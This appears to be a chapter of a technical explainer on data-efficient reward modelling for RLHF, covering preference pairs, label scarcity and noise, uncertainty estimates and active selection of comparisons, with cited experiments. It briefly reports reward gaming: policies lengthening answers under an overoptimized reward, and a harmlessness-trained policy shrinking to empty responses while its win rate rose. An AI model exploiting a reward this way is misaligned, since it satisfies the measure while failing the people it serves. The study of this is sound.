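# Data-efficient reward modelling for under-represented objectives

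## Reward models, preference pairs and what makes an objective under-represented

Reward modelling turns judgments about a language model's responses into a score, which further training then increases. A language model that has only learned to predict text can write useful, false or dangerous answers, so developers train it again towards the qualities they want. Because nobody has a formula for helpfulness or honesty, they ask people or other models which of two responses is better and fit a second model, the reward model, to their judgments. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

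An *objective* is a quality that training should increase, with its own standard for which response is better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) trained reward models on 26 million curated comparisons for general preference, the overall verdict on which of two answers is better. A narrower objective, such as admitting ignorance or respecting the norms of a small community, may have only a few hundred. An objective is *under-represented* when its judgments are too few, or too uninformative, to train a reliable reward on their own. Developers can choose more carefully which comparisons to label, use models to generate labels or whole comparisons, or borrow from objectives with more data. How well these methods work depends on how comparisons are turned into a reward.

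### From comparisons to scores

The raw material is the *preference pair*: a prompt $x$, two responses, and a label saying which response is better under a given objective. Call the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. A *reward model* reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with labels, almost everyone assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

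$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels probable, by minimising the average over all pairs of

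$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 for a tied pair, 0.13 for a pair in the right order by 2 points, and 2.13 for a pair in the wrong order by 2 points. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the two scores has magnitude $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$, which is the probability the model assigns to the wrong order. Pairs that the model already orders correctly with confidence therefore contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

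*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on score differences. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself and cannot be compared with a 3 on another prompt.

The standard way to build a reward model is to take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer, called the *head*, that maps the model's internal state at the last token to a single number (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *WorldPM*). Everything beneath the head comes from pre-training on text, which is why thousands of preference pairs can be enough where training from scratch would take far more.

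With several objectives, a developer can train one reward model for each, or put several heads on a shared body. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses a shared body. Annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and five heads learned to predict these ratings directly, by squared error, so their scores are comparable across prompts. A single head trained on overall preference learns whatever trade-off between objectives is implicit in the annotators' judgements, and giving honesty more weight later requires new labels. With separate heads, the developer can adjust the trade-off by choosing weights $w_k$ and rewarding the policy with $\sum_k w_k r_k$, but each head needs its own labels.

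When heads share a body, a head with little data can use features learned from the other heads' labels, but it can also end up copying one of those heads. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.943, so a correctness head that only reproduced helpfulness would still appear to predict correctness very well.

### From scores to a policy

The *policy* is the language model that the scores are for. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely:

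$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises this movement. Best-of-N sampling is a simpler procedure that leaves the policy unchanged. It draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers like to use it in experiments because it lets them test the reward model without the complications of reinforcement learning.

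*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to drop the separate reward model. The maximisation above has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out: $\pi^*(y|x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Since $Z$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes a difference, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

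$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the *implicit reward*, and it lets any model trained with DPO score responses without a reward head. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it tends to score responses less well than an explicit reward model. DPO removes a training stage but doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, so a shortage of labels hurts it in the same way.

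### Four kinds of scarcity

An objective can be short of data in four ways, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

An objective is most obviously under-represented when it has few labels in total. For example, a team might have 300 judgments on honesty and no way to get more. With so few labels, a reward model can learn accidental patterns in the sample instead of honesty, such as favouring longer answers because the honest ones happened to be longer.

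An objective can also have a decent number of labels and still make up a small share of a pooled dataset. If 5,000 honesty pairs are mixed with 495,000 helpfulness pairs, honesty supplies 1% of the terms in the average loss, and the other 99% mostly determine the shared parameters. Reweighting helps. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, reports that in 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran separate annotation projects for helpfulness and harmlessness, then reweighted the two to manage the tension between them. A larger weight increases the influence of existing labels but adds no information to them (experiments on unequal shares are covered in "Joint training with better-supplied objectives").

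The third kind of under-representation, and the easiest to miss, is a shortage of *conflict pairs*, meaning pairs on which two objectives prefer different responses. For example, if a dataset has 1,000 pairs with honesty labels, the more honest response might also be the more helpful one in 950 of them. In the other 50, the less honest response is the more helpful one, perhaps because a confident guess looks more useful than an admission of ignorance. A model that has learned only helpfulness would get the 950 right and the 50 wrong, and so score 95% on honesty. Only the 50 conflict pairs provide evidence about how the two objectives differ.

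Minimising the loss does not fix this. Suppose helpfulness is the model's only feature, and the model gives the more helpful response the same lead $g$ in every pair. Each agreeing pair pushes $g$ up by $1-\sigma(g)$, and each conflict pair pushes it down by $\sigma(g)$. The pushes balance when $950\,(1-\sigma(g)) = 50\,\sigma(g)$, which gives $\sigma(g) = 0.95$ and a lead of about 2.9. The model is then 95% confident in the more helpful response in every pair, including the 50 where it is wrong. It is perfectly calibrated over the whole dataset, so a calibration check would not reveal the problem either. To do better, the model needs a second feature that identifies the 50 conflict pairs, and it has only those 50 examples to learn it from. Even if it learned that feature perfectly, overall accuracy would rise by only five points, which affects how large a test set has to be ("Testing the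 new reward and using it alongside others").

Datasets vary widely in how often their objectives conflict. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the pairs on which at least two objectives disagree. In the original HelpSteer data, these made up 11.9% of pairs with three objectives and 17.9% with five. In BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions, helpfulness and harmlessness disagreed on 53.8% of pairs. HH-RLHF, the dataset from Anthropic's 2022 work, is at the other extreme. Its helpful and harmless subsets have under 1% of their prompts in common, and *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) found no pair whose label flips between them. A model can therefore fit the combined data by being helpful on one kind of prompt and harmless on another, without ever having to choose between the two.

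In Li and colleagues' experiments, policies got worse on both objectives as the share of conflict pairs rose, and some developers filter these pairs out for that reason. For an under-represented objective, this filtering removes the pairs that define it. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* that excluding conflict pairs indiscriminately can discard useful supervision and make the resulting policy worse.

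The fourth kind of scarcity is a lack of labels on the sort of response the policy will actually produce. Honesty labels on short factual answers are little help in judging a policy that now writes long arguments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns that longer is better without limit, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after this stops being true. More of the same data does not fix this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues formally that once the policy has moved, a reward model fitted to the old responses need not be the best fit to the new ones, even with unlimited labels on the old. This assumes that the reward model cannot represent the true reward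 exactly everywhere, which is surely the normal case. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, report that reward models with a scalar head still degrade when the domain, difficulty or format of their inputs shifts.

The relevance of preference data can matter much more than its size. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports tests in which 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

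### How few comparisons are too few

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's paper is also the usual reference for the smallest workable dataset. They mainly studied how far a policy can optimise an imperfect reward before true quality falls. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of runs, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response it scored higher as the preferred one. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on subsets of those labels.

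Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size had a loss close to that of random guessing, and optimising against them gained little gold reward. Above that point, all of them improved with more data, the larger ones generally faster. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to start improving, though Gao and colleagues note that this contradicted other internal results and could be a quirk of the set-up. They also checked whether the small datasets allowed too few training steps. Four passes over the same pairs did not change the gold score, while one pass over four times as many pairs gave a much better score, so the small datasets lacked information rather than training steps.

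The 2,000 figure came from GPT-3-era models, noiseless labels and one broad notion of quality, though people often cite it as if it were a constant. Later work has revised this account in two respects.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the starting policy, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the labels give no information about any others. If true rewards follow a bell curve, the best of $2M$ draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average, so no method can gain more than that. They also trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the curve $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained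 99% of the variation in the peak reward of their smallest proxy. On that curve, going from 600 comparisons to 6,000 raises the peak reward slightly more than going from 30,000 to 300,000, with a fiftieth of the labels. The law also implies that a policy trained on a scarce objective should stay closer to its starting point, because $K$ ought to grow no faster than $\log M$.

The models have also changed. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained a simple linear classifier on the internal activations of a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, using 500 labelled pairs, a quarter of the old threshold. It picked the preferred response 57.7% of the time on HH-RLHF and, on two datasets of general response quality, 62.1% (UltraFeedback) and 75.3% (Nectar). Human annotators agree with each other on only about 63%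 of the HH-RLHF pairs, so 57.7% is a better result than it looks. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on Wang, Dong and colleagues' 10,000 HelpSteer2 pairs scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 73.9% for the same base model trained on the much larger HH-RLHF.

So 2,000 labels is no longer the minimum. The minimum has probably dropped further for objectives the model learned more about in pre-training. General response quality is an easy case, but an unusual community's idea of tact might still need thousands of labels.

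### Random and systematic error

For a scarce objective, the kind of mistake annotators make matters more than the number. Suppose each label flips at random with probability $\varepsilon$. A response that truly wins with probability $p$ then appears to win with probability $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$. With $p = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, this is 0.62, so the labels still favour the same response, but with less confidence.

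Experiments support this up to a point. When Shen, Sharma and Qin flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets, their reward models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy, while their predicted probabilities drifted towards 50%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that RewardBench scores fell from 0.843 with clean labels to 0.804 with a quarter of the labels corrupted at random, and to 0.757 with half corrupted.

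Averaging out random label noise takes more labels, however. Random flips at rate $\varepsilon$ shrink the signal by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, so reaching the same precision takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, or roughly six times as many at 30%. An objective with 26 million pairs can tolerate this loss, unlike one with 300. Conflict pairs are affected most. In the example of 1,000 pairs, flipping 10% of the honesty labels turns 95 of the 950 agreeing pairs into apparent conflicts and leaves 45 real ones, so about two thirds of the apparent evidence about the difference between honesty and helpfulness is noise.

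A *systematic* error recurs for the same kind of response, and collecting more labels does not remove it. Suppose careful judges would prefer a hedged answer to a confident one 60% of the time, but hurried annotators, who like a confident tone, prefer the hedged answer only 45% of the time. A hundred labels from the hurried annotators would give an estimate of 45%, give or take 5 points. Ten thousand would shrink the margin to half a point but leave the estimate at 45%, so the reward model would become more certain of the wrong answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which examines biases caused by annotators' condition while they work, argues that reward models absorb such errors because a consistent bias is indistinguishable from a preference in the labels. Held-out pairs from the same annotators share the bias, so test accuracy does not reveal it.

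Even when labelling errors have no consistent direction, they do more harm if they are clustered than if they are scattered. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF in different ways. Swapping the pairs with the widest score margins left the signal largely intact, but the same number of swaps on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. Annotators are also most likely to make mistakes on close pairs. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that picked the wrong preferred response in nearly half of all examples and went unnoticed until someone inspected the data by hand, months after release.

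### Why the cost grows with the number of objectives

Annotators must judge each pair of responses separately for each objective, because the more helpful response may not be the more honest one. Vu and colleagues therefore count one unit of cost for each combination of pair and objective, so labelling $N$ pairs under $K$ objectives costs $N \times K$ units.

The number of pairs understates the labelling required, because good labels need more than one annotator. In HelpSteer2, at least three people each gave five ratings to every one of the 21,362 responses, so its roughly 10,000 pairs required at least 320,000 individual ratings. The team and its contractor discarded about half of the data they collected.

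Some objectives also take more annotation effort than others. After filtering, agreement between the HelpSteer2 annotators was 0.79 for helpfulness and 0.43 for coherence (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so each coherence rating carries less information. Factual claims are also slow to judge. The annotation rules for the Skywork data required people to use a search engine for them.

Under a fixed labelling budget, each added objective leaves fewer labels for the others. Vu and colleagues allowed 1,800 labels per experiment. An equal split would give 900 labels to each of two objectives, or 360 to each of five.

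## Choosing which comparisons to label

A small labelling budget goes further if annotators label comparisons whose outcomes the reward model cannot already predict. Methods that select training examples in this way are called *active learning*. In reward modelling, an *acquisition rule* is the formula that decides which pair of responses an annotator should compare next. The rules below choose comparisons for one objective at a time. "Choosing which objective to label" covers how to divide a budget between objectives.

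### One round of querying

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) uses a pipeline with the usual five steps. In each round, 30 language models respond to each of 64 prompts. A reward model scores every response and estimates how uncertain each score is. For each prompt, the acquisition rule picks one of the 435 possible pairs of responses, and an annotator decides which response in the pair is better. The reward model then trains on all the labels collected so far, and the next round starts with 64 new prompts. The natural baseline is to pick two responses at random, which requires no scores.

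Active querying saves labels but uses more computing. Melikidze and colleagues estimate 600 GPU-hours for generating the responses and 32 for running the active learning loop. They spent another 600 judging all 30 responses to every prompt to compare many rules on the same data, but in ordinary use only the two selected responses need judging. Generating 30 responses to use two makes sense when each label takes an expert several minutes, but it is wasteful when labels are cheap.

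### Estimating uncertainty

A reward model may predict a 50% probability that one response is preferred to another because it has too little data to tell them apart, or because they are equally good. More labels help only in the first case, which is called *epistemic uncertainty*. Most acquisition rules need an estimate of this uncertainty that is separate from label noise.

The commonest estimate comes from an ensemble. Several small heads read the same features from a frozen language model, the *backbone*. They start from different random weights, and each produces its own score $r_k$. The reward is the average of the $K$ scores and the uncertainty is their standard deviation:

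$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k(x,y), \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k \big(r_k(x,y) - r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

Adding and subtracting a multiple of $u$ gives an upper bound $\bar r = r + \beta u$ and a lower bound $\underline r = r - \beta u$. (This $\beta$ sets the width of the interval and has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in DPO.) Putting the bounds into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the highest and lowest plausible probability that response $j$ beats response $k$:

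$$\bar p_{jk} = \sigma(\bar r_j - \underline r_k), \qquad \underline p_{jk} = \sigma(\underline r_j - \bar r_k)$$

The standard deviation is only meaningful with two corrections. The first is needed because heads can drift apart by a constant without changing their predictions. If one head scores two responses at 1 and 3 and another scores them at 11 and 13, both predict the same gap, yet the standard deviation of each response's score across the two heads is about 7. A penalty on the sum of the two scores prevents this by keeping every head centred on zero. The second correction is a penalty that holds each head close to its random starting weights, so that the heads do not all converge on one solution and lose the disagreement the method depends on.

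Retraining heads on a frozen backbone takes little compute, but the heads can differ only in how they use features the backbone already computes. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains small matrices added to a model's layers and leaves the original weights unchanged. An ensemble of LoRA adapters takes more compute, but its members can also differ in the features they compute.

A Bayesian last layer needs only one head. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of the backbone's features $z$ and works out how tightly the labelled pairs constrain the weights:

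$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i (z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top$$

Here $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the features of the winner and loser in labelled pair $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior favouring small weights. The uncertainty is large when a response's features point in a direction along which few labelled pairs differ.

In *RewardUQ*, Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026) compared these three methods with a fourth, which switches off random parts of a DPO-trained model and measures how much its implicit reward changes. They counted a prediction as confident when the intervals of the two responses did not overlap. Their ranking score credits confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes.

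The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The backbone mattered more than the method. Both frozen-backbone methods did much better with a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which had already learned from 26 million comparisons, than with a general-purpose Qwen 3 model. With Qwen 3, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and the dropout method, which can retrain the features. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overconfidence.

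For a scarce objective, this is a good reason to start from an existing reward model, although the evidence is indirect. The smallest training set in *RewardUQ* had about 62,000 pairs, and the methods could rank differently with only 300. The study also measured the uncertainty estimates without using them to choose which comparisons to label.

Disagreement between heads does not reveal systematic error, because heads trained on the same labels learn the same annotator bias. A biased score can therefore look certain. This also limits the other main use of uncertainty estimates, sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge during policy training ("Testing the new reward and using it alongside others").

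### Acquisition rules

Suppose one prompt has four candidate responses, with scores of 3.0 ± 0.2 for A, 2.8 ± 0.3 for B, 1.5 ± 1.5 for C and −2.0 ± 0.5 for D. The simplest rule, entropy sampling, picks the pair whose predicted preference probability is closest to 50%, which here is A and B at 55%. The weakness of this rule is that A and B may be equally good, in which case the label is random.

InfoMax, the maximum-uncertainty rule in Melikidze and colleagues' comparison, looks for the widest range of plausible probabilities:

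$$\arg\max_{j \neq k}\; \bar p_{jk} - \underline p_{jk}$$

It selects B and C, because the probability that B wins could be anything from 38% to 96%.

**Fisher information.** A different approach asks how precisely a batch of labels would pin down the weights of the reward model's last layer. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, took the answer from the statistics of experimental design. If $d_i$ is the difference between the features of the two responses in pair $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the first one wins, the Fisher information of a batch is

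$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the label. It equals 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0475 at $p = 0.95$. If the features differ by the same amount within each pair, a pair at $p = 0.5$ therefore provides about five times as much information as a pair at $p = 0.95$, whose label is nearly known in advance.

$\mathcal{I}$ is a matrix, so a selection rule has to reduce it to one number. *D-optimal design* picks the batch with the largest determinant, which penalises redundancy. For example, if two pairs at even odds in a two-feature model differ only in the first feature, the matrix has diagonal entries of 0.5 and 0, and its determinant is zero because the labels give no information about the second feature. If each pair differs in its own feature, both entries are 0.25 and the determinant is 0.0625. Entropy sampling would rate the two batches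 equally. Checking every possible batch is infeasible, so Shen and colleagues estimate how strongly each pair affects the determinant and choose the pairs with the largest effect. A "past-aware" version also counts the information in labels from earlier rounds.

The study compared eight methods on the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF, using three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, a method selected between 125 and 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates. The two D-optimal versions ranked new responses most accurately and varied least between runs. They did better with small batches and frequent retraining, which is practical because retraining on 10,000 labels took only minutes. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts improved every method, especially entropy sampling. However, the labels came from existing reward models instead of human annotators,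 so they probably fitted the assumptions behind the formula better than human labels would.

**Undecided order.** Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to design criteria that consider only how wide an interval is. A score gap of 5 ± 3 is very uncertain, but there is little doubt about which response is better. Their greedy rule subtracts the estimated gap from the half-width of its interval and picks the pair with the largest result:

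$$\arg\max_{j \neq k}\; D_{jk} - |r_j - r_k|$$

The result is how much the interval must shrink to exclude zero. If $D_{jk}$ is the sum of the two margins, the result is 1.8 − 1.3 = 0.5 for B and C and 0.3 for A and B, and every pair that includes D is already settled.

Zhao and Jun also prove a guarantee for a more elaborate algorithm. Earlier guarantees covered the worst case, whereas theirs is *instance-dependent*, meaning that the number of labels depends on how close the actual pairs are. Its leading term is

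$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\max_{z}\frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} z}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2}$$

where $z$ is now the feature difference of a pair, $\theta^*$ holds the true weights and $\lambda$ is the share of labels that each pair receives. The numerator is the variance of the estimated gap under that allocation, and the denominator is the square of the true gap. Close pairs need more labels, and the best allocation gives them more.

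They work out one case in which this makes a large difference. Of $d$ unrelated pairs, one has a small gap $\epsilon$ and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule that reduces every interval equally needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while the greedy rule needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

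The constants in the proof are large, however, so it shows how the number of labels needed scales but is not a guide to an actual budget. The proven algorithm begins with a warm-up phase that, by its formula, takes more than 13 million labels for a model with 100 features. The algorithm also requires annotators to label every pair from its main rounds a second time, because the confidence bound in the proof does not hold for pairs chosen using earlier labels. The proof also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, with no exact ties. The greedy rule has no warm-up phase, and Zhao and Jun report that it performed better than existing methods on real and synthetic preference data.

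**Largest plausible gap.** Melikidze and colleagues proposed two rules that go the other way and look for pairs with a clear winner. DeltaUCB takes the pair with the highest plausible probability of a win:

$$\arg\max_{j \neq k}\; \bar p_{jk}$$

In the example it selects A, which has the highest upper bound, and D, which has the lowest lower bound. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) adds chance by drawing a random score for each response from within its bounds and selecting the highest, then drawing again and selecting the lowest. D is certain to be the lowest here, but it could be paired with A, B or occasionally C.

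### Why obvious comparisons can teach more

A pair like A and D can be the better choice for several reasons, even though it looks like a waste of a label. The predicted probability that A wins is 99.3%, so $p(1-p)$ is 0.0066, a thirty-seventh of the value for A and B.

The first is the other factor in the Fisher formula, the difference in features. If two responses barely differ in a feature, a label gives little information about that feature's weight, however uncertain the outcome. Responses that are far apart in quality usually differ more in their features. In a model with a single feature and a weight of 1, the score gap $g$ equals the feature difference, and the information in a label is $g^2p(1-p)$. This is 0.01 for A and B, which have a gap of 0.2, and 0.17 for A and D, which have a gap of 5. The maximum of 0.44 occurs at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of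 the time.

Label noise is another reason to choose clear pairs, but only if it is concentrated on the close ones. By the earlier formula for random flips, an even pair carries less information than a cleanly labelled pair whose stronger response wins 95% of the time once annotators flip more than about 28% of the even pair's labels. Noise spread evenly over all pairs favours close pairs instead. With 10% of all labels flipped, the even pair's advantage grows from five times to thirteen, because a lopsided pair is informative only through how rarely the weaker response wins, and random flips obscure that rate. Human errors do cluster on close pairs, where Wu found them most damaging.

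Systematic errors strengthen the case against seeking out near-ties. Suppose annotators like a confident tone, and it adds half a point to the score they give a response. In a tied pair, the confident response then wins 62% of the time instead of 50%. In a pair where the better response leads by 3 points and the worse one has the confident tone, the better response wins 92% of the time instead of 95%. A rule that seeks out near-ties therefore fills the dataset with pairs whose labels the bias affects most, and the reward model learns the bias faster than it would from random pairs.

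Pairs that differ in quality also help policy training, because the policy learns little from DPO about what to avoid when both responses are excellent. Melikidze and colleagues also tested double Thompson sampling (DTS), an older rule that selects two responses that could each be the best. On their judge's scale of 1 to 5, DTS chose pairs in which the winner averaged 4.86 and the loser 4.58, compared with 4.75 and 1.97 for DRTS.

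Choosing pairs with wide gaps has a serious drawback for an under-represented objective, because few of them will be conflict pairs. A very weak model's response is usually less helpful, less honest and less accurate than a strong model's. A team can compute the gap on that objective alone, but if the team's honesty score still mostly reflects helpfulness, the pairs with the widest honesty gaps will have wide helpfulness gaps too.

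### What ActiveUltraFeedback gained

Melikidze and colleagues tested their rules on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The responses came from 30 models in 12 families, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters. The annotator was a *judge*, a language model that labels or scores responses. It rated each response for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average rating was labelled as preferred.

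The researchers built a dataset with each rule and trained two models on it, always starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. They tested the first, a reward model, on RewardBench 2, and the second, a policy trained with DPO, on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general response quality. The table gives the gains over the starting model, which scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2 and averaged 0.506 on the other four tests. In MaxMin, the judge scores all 30 responses, and the best is paired with the worst.

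| Selection method | Responses judged per prompt | Reward model gain | DPO policy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| DTS | 2 | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| MaxMin | 30 | +0.318 | +0.111 |

They treat a difference of 0.02 on RewardBench 2, or 0.008 on the average of the other tests, as real. By that standard, DeltaUCB beat random selection for reward models, and InfoMax, which selects for maximum uncertainty, fell just short. With DPO, InfoMax did worse than random selection. It often selected responses from small, older models because their quality is unpredictable, and even the winning responses in its comparisons averaged only 3.67 out of 5.

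The figure in the paper's abstract, "as little as one-sixth" of the data, applies to DPO. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection, a saving of one third.

Even the reward-model result is less secure than it looks in the table. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the active runs with five random seeds, the average gain was 0.282 for DeltaUCB and 0.277 for DRTS, about the same as the 0.278 for random selection in the main experiment. The repeat may have used settings tuned for DPO, which would explain part of the drop. But in the main experiment, the team chose each active method's settings from a grid of 12 combinations by their scores on RewardBench 2, the same test it used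 to report the results. If all 12 settings were equally good, the best score would still be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average by chance. Going by the spread between seeds, that is 0.04 for DRTS, enough to cover its whole lead over random selection, and 0.02 for DeltaUCB, a third of its lead.

DeltaUCB also beat random selection on three other collections of prompts, by 0.023 to 0.039. It therefore probably helps reward models a little, though probably by less than 0.061. A team with a scarce objective would find the tuning hard to copy, because each setting sends different pairs to the annotators, and trying 12 settings could take up to 12 times the labels. Melikidze and colleagues could do it because their judge had already scored every response.

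The gain with DPO is much larger than the variation between seeds, but the gain is smaller with two alternative training methods, IPO and SimPO. DRTS beat random selection from the full set of prompts by 0.081 with DPO, 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. With maximum uncertainty selection and IPO, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 76% to almost zero.

A fixed pairing of one strong and one weak model, which used no labels, did slightly better than any active rule with DPO (+0.137) but produced a poor reward model (+0.100). "Building pairs whose order is known in advance" covers that method.

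### When random selection does as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit from active selection in online DPO, where the policy writes new responses throughout training and a judge labels them. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters for harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, with judges ranging from a weak older reward model to the GPT-5 family. Their main measure was the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained policy's response to the starting model's.

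On harmlessness, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection had a higher win rate than active selection for all three models tested. For Qwen3-1.7B, the win rates were 85% and 66%. With a strong open reward model as the judge, the two methods were within about four points of each other. Each cycle of querying and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 with random selection. This extra time is hard to justify when a model supplies labels in moments, but it matters much less when the labels come from human experts.

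Active selection did help prevent collapse. Oh and colleagues tracked each policy's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, which harmlessness training should leave roughly unchanged. When Gemma-2B trained against Beaver, a safety reward model, random selection lowered accuracy by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9 over three runs. One run losing nearly 30 points and two losing none would give roughly these figures. With active selection, accuracy rose by 0.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. With the weakest judge, accuracy fell by 12.4 points under random selection and 0.4 points under active selection.

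The collapses also show why the win rate is a poor guide by itself. In one Gemma-2B run against Beaver, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero by step 500, while the win rate rose above 70%, since an empty response is harmless.

### Why the two studies disagree

The rule Oh and colleagues tested has two stages. It first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, and then, among those, the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The second stage is a gap rule, like the one Melikidze and colleagues tested.

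The difference in response pools is a better explanation. Melikidze and colleagues chose among responses from 30 very different models, while Oh and colleagues chose among several samples from one policy, where large differences in quality are rarer. Melikidze and colleagues tested part of this by running DRTS with DPO on smaller pools. The gain was 0.112 with all 30 models, 0.090 with only the five largest and five smallest, and 0.017 with the 15 largest, which was less than random selection had achieved with the full pool. A rule that selects for wide gaps in quality cannot help much when every response is good. However, they did not report random selection on the smaller pools, so DRTS may still have beaten it there.

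A varied pool is not always necessary for training a reward model. Shen and colleagues drew ten candidate responses per prompt from one language model at a time, and D-optimal selection still did best. It beat several methods, including their version of a gap rule, which takes the pairs with the largest difference in predicted reward. Differences in features seem to be enough for learning a reward, whereas DPO benefits from differences in quality.

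The source of the scores probably matters as well. Melikidze and colleagues put their 20 heads on a Skywork-Reward-V2 backbone, so even the first round used features trained on preference data. Oh and colleagues used the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of the policy in training. At the first step the policy and the reference are the same model, so every response has an implicit reward of zero and the rule has no gaps to rank. No experiment has separated the effect of the score source from that of the lack of variety in the pool.

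### The first queries

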